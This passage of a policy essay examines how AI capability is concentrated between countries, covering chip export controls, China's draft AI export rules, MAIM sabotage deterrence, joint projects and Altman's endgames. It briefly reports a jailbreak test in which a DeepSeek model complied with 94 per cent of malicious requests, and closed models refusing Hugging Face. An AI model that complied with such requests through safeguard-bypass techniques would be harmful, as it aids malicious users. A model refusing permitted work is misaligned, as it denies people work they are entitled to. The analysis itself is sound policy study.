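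Finally, a ruler may change the law. An AI that followed German law after March 1933 would have carried out decrees issued under the Enabling Act. Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize or entrench power, even by legal means, but private companies would then have to define illegitimate uses of power and would be setting limits on elected governments. A legislature could write that definition instead, with the opposition's agreement, before any of its members knows who will control the strongest AI.

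## Balance between countries

Antitrust law and licensing apply within one country, so a country could enforce every rule discussed so far and still hold most of the world's AI capability. If American authorities divided the five largest owners' 71 per cent of the world's AI compute equally among those companies, each would have about 14 per cent, but the United States would still have 71 per cent. This national concentration matters less while the companies compete and the government cannot direct them, but a president who took command of the industry would gain control of the whole 71 per cent at once.

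Domestic limits on AI development also affect the balance between countries. The usual objection to one country slowing down alone is that it would lose its lead. Suppose capability normally doubles every three months and American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If a speed limit makes American capability double only every six months, the Chinese developers catch up after a year.

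Measures against a foreign rival can strengthen the leading companies at home. If the United States bars chip sales to China and other buyers take those chips in proportion to what they already own, the five largest American owners get about three-quarters of them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Hugging Face relied on one when American closed models refused to help it. Weakening the companies that make these models would remove some of the strongest competition that American developers of closed models face.

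### The case for a democratic lead

Some people prefer a lead for democracies to a balance between countries. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in model capability by 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

The main argument is that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out repression, including surveillance and arrests, and that powerful AI may remove that need. Ball makes the same point about governments in general, but Anthropic applies it to the Chinese Communist Party, which already uses facial recognition and mass data collection to control people in Xinjiang.

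The paper also predicts that AI will shift the military balance quickly. A state that controls a new model could deploy its abilities in the field within weeks. China's army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to its hacking abilities.

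Finally, Anthropic argues that a close race makes everyone less careful, because companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

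The argument about racing fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader who is far enough ahead takes full precautions. But the proposed lead would be very large. American companies own about 14 times as much compute as Chinese ones. If capability doubles every six months, models 12 months ahead are four times as productive, so the American companies could do roughly 55 times as much useful work. With a 24-month lead, they could do more than 200 times as much.

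The lead would also be more American than democratic. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every frontier developer is in the United States, and allies mostly buy from it. A month after the paper appeared, the Fable 5 directive cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else.

The two largest routes to extreme concentration that nonplus describes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Anthropic's plan would make the first less likely but could make the second more dangerous, because no foreign country would be strong enough to resist the alliance. Anthropic's paper recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, but no new check on the American government.

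Anthropic expects that a large lead will make China more willing to cooperate on safety. The closest precedent is discouraging. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own bomb. One case proves little, but a country that expects to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to stop the leader or catch up by any means.

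### Chip controls and limits on distillation

American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and are meant to limit how much compute China can get. Chinese manufacturers therefore cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and struggle to produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

There are two main ways around the controls. Smugglers bring chips in illegally, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, because the law covers chip sales but not remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May. Remote access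 probably matters more than smuggling, because rented chips may roughly double the compute that Chinese companies can use.

Anthropic says Chinese companies also open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. It wants Congress to make this clearly illegal and American developers to share information about suspicious accounts with each other and the government. These measures can't fully work while the models are on sale, because a distiller looks much like any other heavy user. Cotra's rule that companies must sell whatever they use internally would therefore help foreign rivals too, unless it allowed sellers to refuse some customers.

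Export controls on chips have so far produced a much wider gap in compute than in model capability. In July the best open models, many of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, as well as to talented researchers. If that is right, closing the loopholes would lengthen the lead considerably. But staying close behind may take far less compute than leading, in which case tighter controls would achieve less.

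Critics of American chip export controls worry that they will push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This is good evidence that China will not catch up by 2028, but weaker evidence about the 2030s. If China no longer needed American chips by then, the United States could not put pressure on it by threatening to withhold them.

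### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls of its own that would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 bans and 26 restrictions. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure.

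According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the restrictions apply to a large model that meets any one of three tests: training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 probably falls well below the first threshold, which the American FRONTIER Act also uses, but it exceeds the second. The ranking test adjusts as the leading models improve, so officials do not have to keep updating it.

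The draft would not affect most foreign users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as well as technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It does cover installing restricted models abroad and, according to 荣, transfers of ownership and foreign takeovers.

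荣 traces the rules partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion. China's government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. The new catalogue would tell companies in advance which technology they cannot take abroad.

China's commerce ministry says the controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry calls the revision routine and not aimed at any particular country. An analyst quoted in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) sees the revision as a response to Western restrictions. Both explanations could be true, since the United States also describes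 its controls as security measures.

The most important question for broad access is how the final rules will treat new open-weight releases. The exemption covers technology that is already public, and the ministry promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. This suggests that a developer might need permission to publish a powerful model for the first time. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. But AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing limited access, countries without frontier developers would depend on permission from one of two governments.

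### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a weaker country could restrain a stronger one, without matching its compute, by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

They start from the claim that one state's bid for AI dominance endangers all the others whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, that state might be able to find every hidden nuclear submarine or block every missile, and its rivals would be at its mercy. If it fails, the AI may be beyond anyone's control.

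Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They watch it through espionage and warn that they will act if it goes too far. If the warning fails, they can quietly corrupt the training run, then attack the data centre's computers and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Since every government knows that its rivals can do this, none attempts such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

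Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop the project in time, so the threat has to work. Suppose that living with a rival is worth 0.8 to a state, total control is worth 1, and a project that rivals have sabotaged leaves it with 0.6. If rivals detect and stop the bid with probability r, making it is worth

(1 − r) × 1 + r × 0.6 = 1 − 0.4r.

This is less than 0.8 only when r is more than 0.5. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of noticing in time and a 70 per cent chance of then succeeding, r is 0.49, and the state should go ahead. If it distrusts its rivals more and values coexistence at only 0.7, r has to exceed 0.75 before the state should hold back.

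Critics doubt that rivals would notice a project in time. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that counting chips and data centres would miss a breakthrough in algorithms. The satellite study of Huawei's Horinger site supports him, since observers cannot tell from cooling towers what the chips are computing. A false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed project, because a country might attack an ordinary training run.

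Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect observation, and that intelligence agencies can learn a lot from a company's staff and communications. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to let each other see more of what happens in their data centres. This would help, but a government that expects sabotage has good reason to withhold information its rivals could use to choose targets.

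Escalation is the more frightening problem, since bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments state in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and that they build data centres far from cities. Better communication would also help. The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. A channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack, although covert sabotage works best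 when it looks like an accident.

Developers can also spread their work over many sites. Destroying Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, would remove less than a quarter as much compute as Google alone owned at the end of 2025. A saboteur can partly get around this by corrupting the code for the training run, which doesn't require reaching every site. But such tampering gets harder as a country's AI gets better at computer security. Rivals who expect to lose the ability to sabotage a project may decide to act while they still can.

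If MAIM works, the United States could not dominate China even if American companies owned 14 times as much compute as Chinese ones. But MAIM is hard to combine with Anthropic's strategy, because a deliberate attempt to get one or two years ahead, with AI speeding up its own development, is close to the kind of project that rivals would sabotage under MAIM. Anthropic predicts that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression. That may be true once the lead exists, but the most dangerous time would probably be while the United States was building it.

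### Pooling by middle powers

Sabotage mainly helps countries with strong intelligence services. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2025) suggests that technically advanced countries other than the United States and China, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together. Each bridge power now has to choose between depending on American or Chinese AI, which the supplier can degrade or cut off, and using less AI and falling behind.

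The G7 countries other than the United States have far less compute than the United States does. The blueprint uses an older dataset and, among the systems it counts, those countries have the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The same dataset puts the EU's share of the world's compute at 5 per cent.

The blueprint's figures on talent are more encouraging. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or now work in countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who left long ago for jobs in California, so it shows how many the project might try to recruit, not how many would come. Better pay may not be enough, because researchers also want to work where the most chips are.

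Training a model costs about the same however many people will use it, which is why sharing the cost makes sense. The blueprint projects these costs:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading compute cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford this. The EU alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, including five gigafactories. If the gigafactories' chips are as fast as assumed earlier, together they would have slightly more compute than Anthropic used in December 2025. But they are due in 2027, when the leading developers will have far more compute, and a developer needs much more than one cluster. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, well over twice the projected cost of the leading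 cluster in 2028.

Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to concentrate on reliable AI for industries that need to trust their tools, and on research that takes less compute. They do not expect it to match American spending, but DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have shown that a developer can get fairly close to the frontier for less money. Segal doubts this will last. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, he expects the gap to widen so much that the middle powers never catch up.

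Even if other countries pool their compute, the United States will still have at least half of the world's total. Everyone outside the five largest American owners and China has about 24 per cent, and some of that belongs to smaller American companies. Pooling would modestly strengthen the participating countries' bargaining position, because countries that can train a good model themselves lose less when a foreign government cuts them off.

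### Inspectors or a single project

Two institutions often serve as models for international control of AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a single research centre that many countries own together. An AI agency like the IAEA would leave several developers in place and check what they do, while a project like CERN would replace them.

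Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines an International AI Agency and a treaty on chips. The agency would help countries agree on common rules for frontier training and then check whether they follow them, eventually by inspecting data centres. The treaty would support the agency with a registry of who owns each advanced chip, and countries that failed inspection could not import more chips. Belfield points out that the chip supply chain is unusually easy to control, because many of its steps have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

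Random checks can be efficient. If a developer secretly uses 1 per cent of its registered chips for a banned training run, and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Counting chips works only for chips on the register. Inspectors would need satellites, informants or power records to find an undeclared data centre. Belfield also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible on a few hundred chips, counting chips would no longer be enough.

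The threat to cut off chips also works much better against some countries than others. Nobody could easily use it against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it would gradually stop working against China as Huawei improved. The nuclear regime has a similar weakness. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the same five keep their nuclear weapons. An AI agency modelled on this regime could make everyone safer while preserving the present inequality between countries. It would also have to limit the leading countries to create a balance.

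A joint project would end the race by concentrating frontier capability in one organisation, putting that organisation above the majority threshold. The members would have to keep control divided among themselves to prevent any one government, or the organisation's own managers, from taking it over.

Voting in proportion to contributions would not prevent one country from dominating. If the United States supplied 71 per cent of the compute and got 71 per cent of the votes, it would win every simple majority. If important decisions needed 80 per cent, it would need partners holding another 9 per cent to act, but it could still block any decision. The International Monetary Fund works somewhat like this. Its biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them. The rules for a dangerous AI system should make new activities hard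 to start and easy to stop. A new training run or a military use might need nearly every member's consent, while two or three members could order a shutdown.

Cryptography could enforce some of these rules. Engineers could encrypt the model's parameters and split the key among seven members so that at least five must agree to unlock the model. Any three members could then block a new use by refusing. Once the model is running, however, whoever controls the building no longer needs the key. The project would therefore need data centres in several countries, with no site able to run the full system alone. Giving every member a copy would protect them better if the host country seized the project, but it would also make theft easier and let any member restart the race.

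By Madison's reasoning, the people who train the model should not appoint those who test it or those who decide who may use it. The project would also have to guarantee members a share of its computing time, or the host could control them by making them wait. Few outside experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty in the project's models, because the project would have absorbed the rival companies that now have that skill.

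Belfield's own version starts with the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects later and seek agreements with adversaries last. He argues that it would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or country. But until the last step, it would be an alliance that held most of the world's compute but excluded China. To the Chinese government, that would look much like the democratic lead that Anthropic wants.

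### Altman's three endgames

Sam Altman compared these possibilities in October 2026, when he spoke to OpenAI's staff about proposals for developing AI safely. The Information first reported the talk in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, based on accounts from people who knew about it. 龙 gives a detailed summary in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*.

Altman preferred an international body like the IAEA that would enforce safety standards. He and two OpenAI colleagues had already proposed one in 2023, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and track compute. He called another option the "Demis plan", after an idea Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had about ten years ago. Under this plan, the main AI companies would merge, or pool their results, in an organisation like CERN that would supply models to the participating countries.

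The last path was the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this plan, one company gets AI to improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and deprives every rival of computing power, which Altman described as "melts everyone else's GPUs". The majority threshold is meant to rule out this outcome. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." Some employees took the description as veiled criticism of Anthropic.

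Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote. He also said that the first two paths need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and that OpenAI cannot let competitors gain on it in the meantime. If every company reasons this way, they may drift towards the outcome they all reject.

龙 reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would support independent evaluators working inside each company. The companies still disagree about whether it should do its own testing or hire others to do it. An industry body can start sooner than a treaty, but it has no power over governments or over developers that do not join.

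### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get governments to agree on principles first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

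These aims overlap with what an inspection body would do, but none of them limits how much capability one country or company may hold. A country with 90 per cent of the world's compute could comply fully. Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries may be the most useful part for the balance of power, because a government that can test models itself does not have to rely on assurances from the US government, the Chinese government or the companies.

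The United States is an obvious obstacle. In September a White House official said that the US would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, lists China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as further obstacles. Burnham can avoid the American objection by relying on existing national institutes. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. But inspectors from national institutes would work for the governments whose companies they inspect, so other countries would have to trust their reports or find a way to check them.
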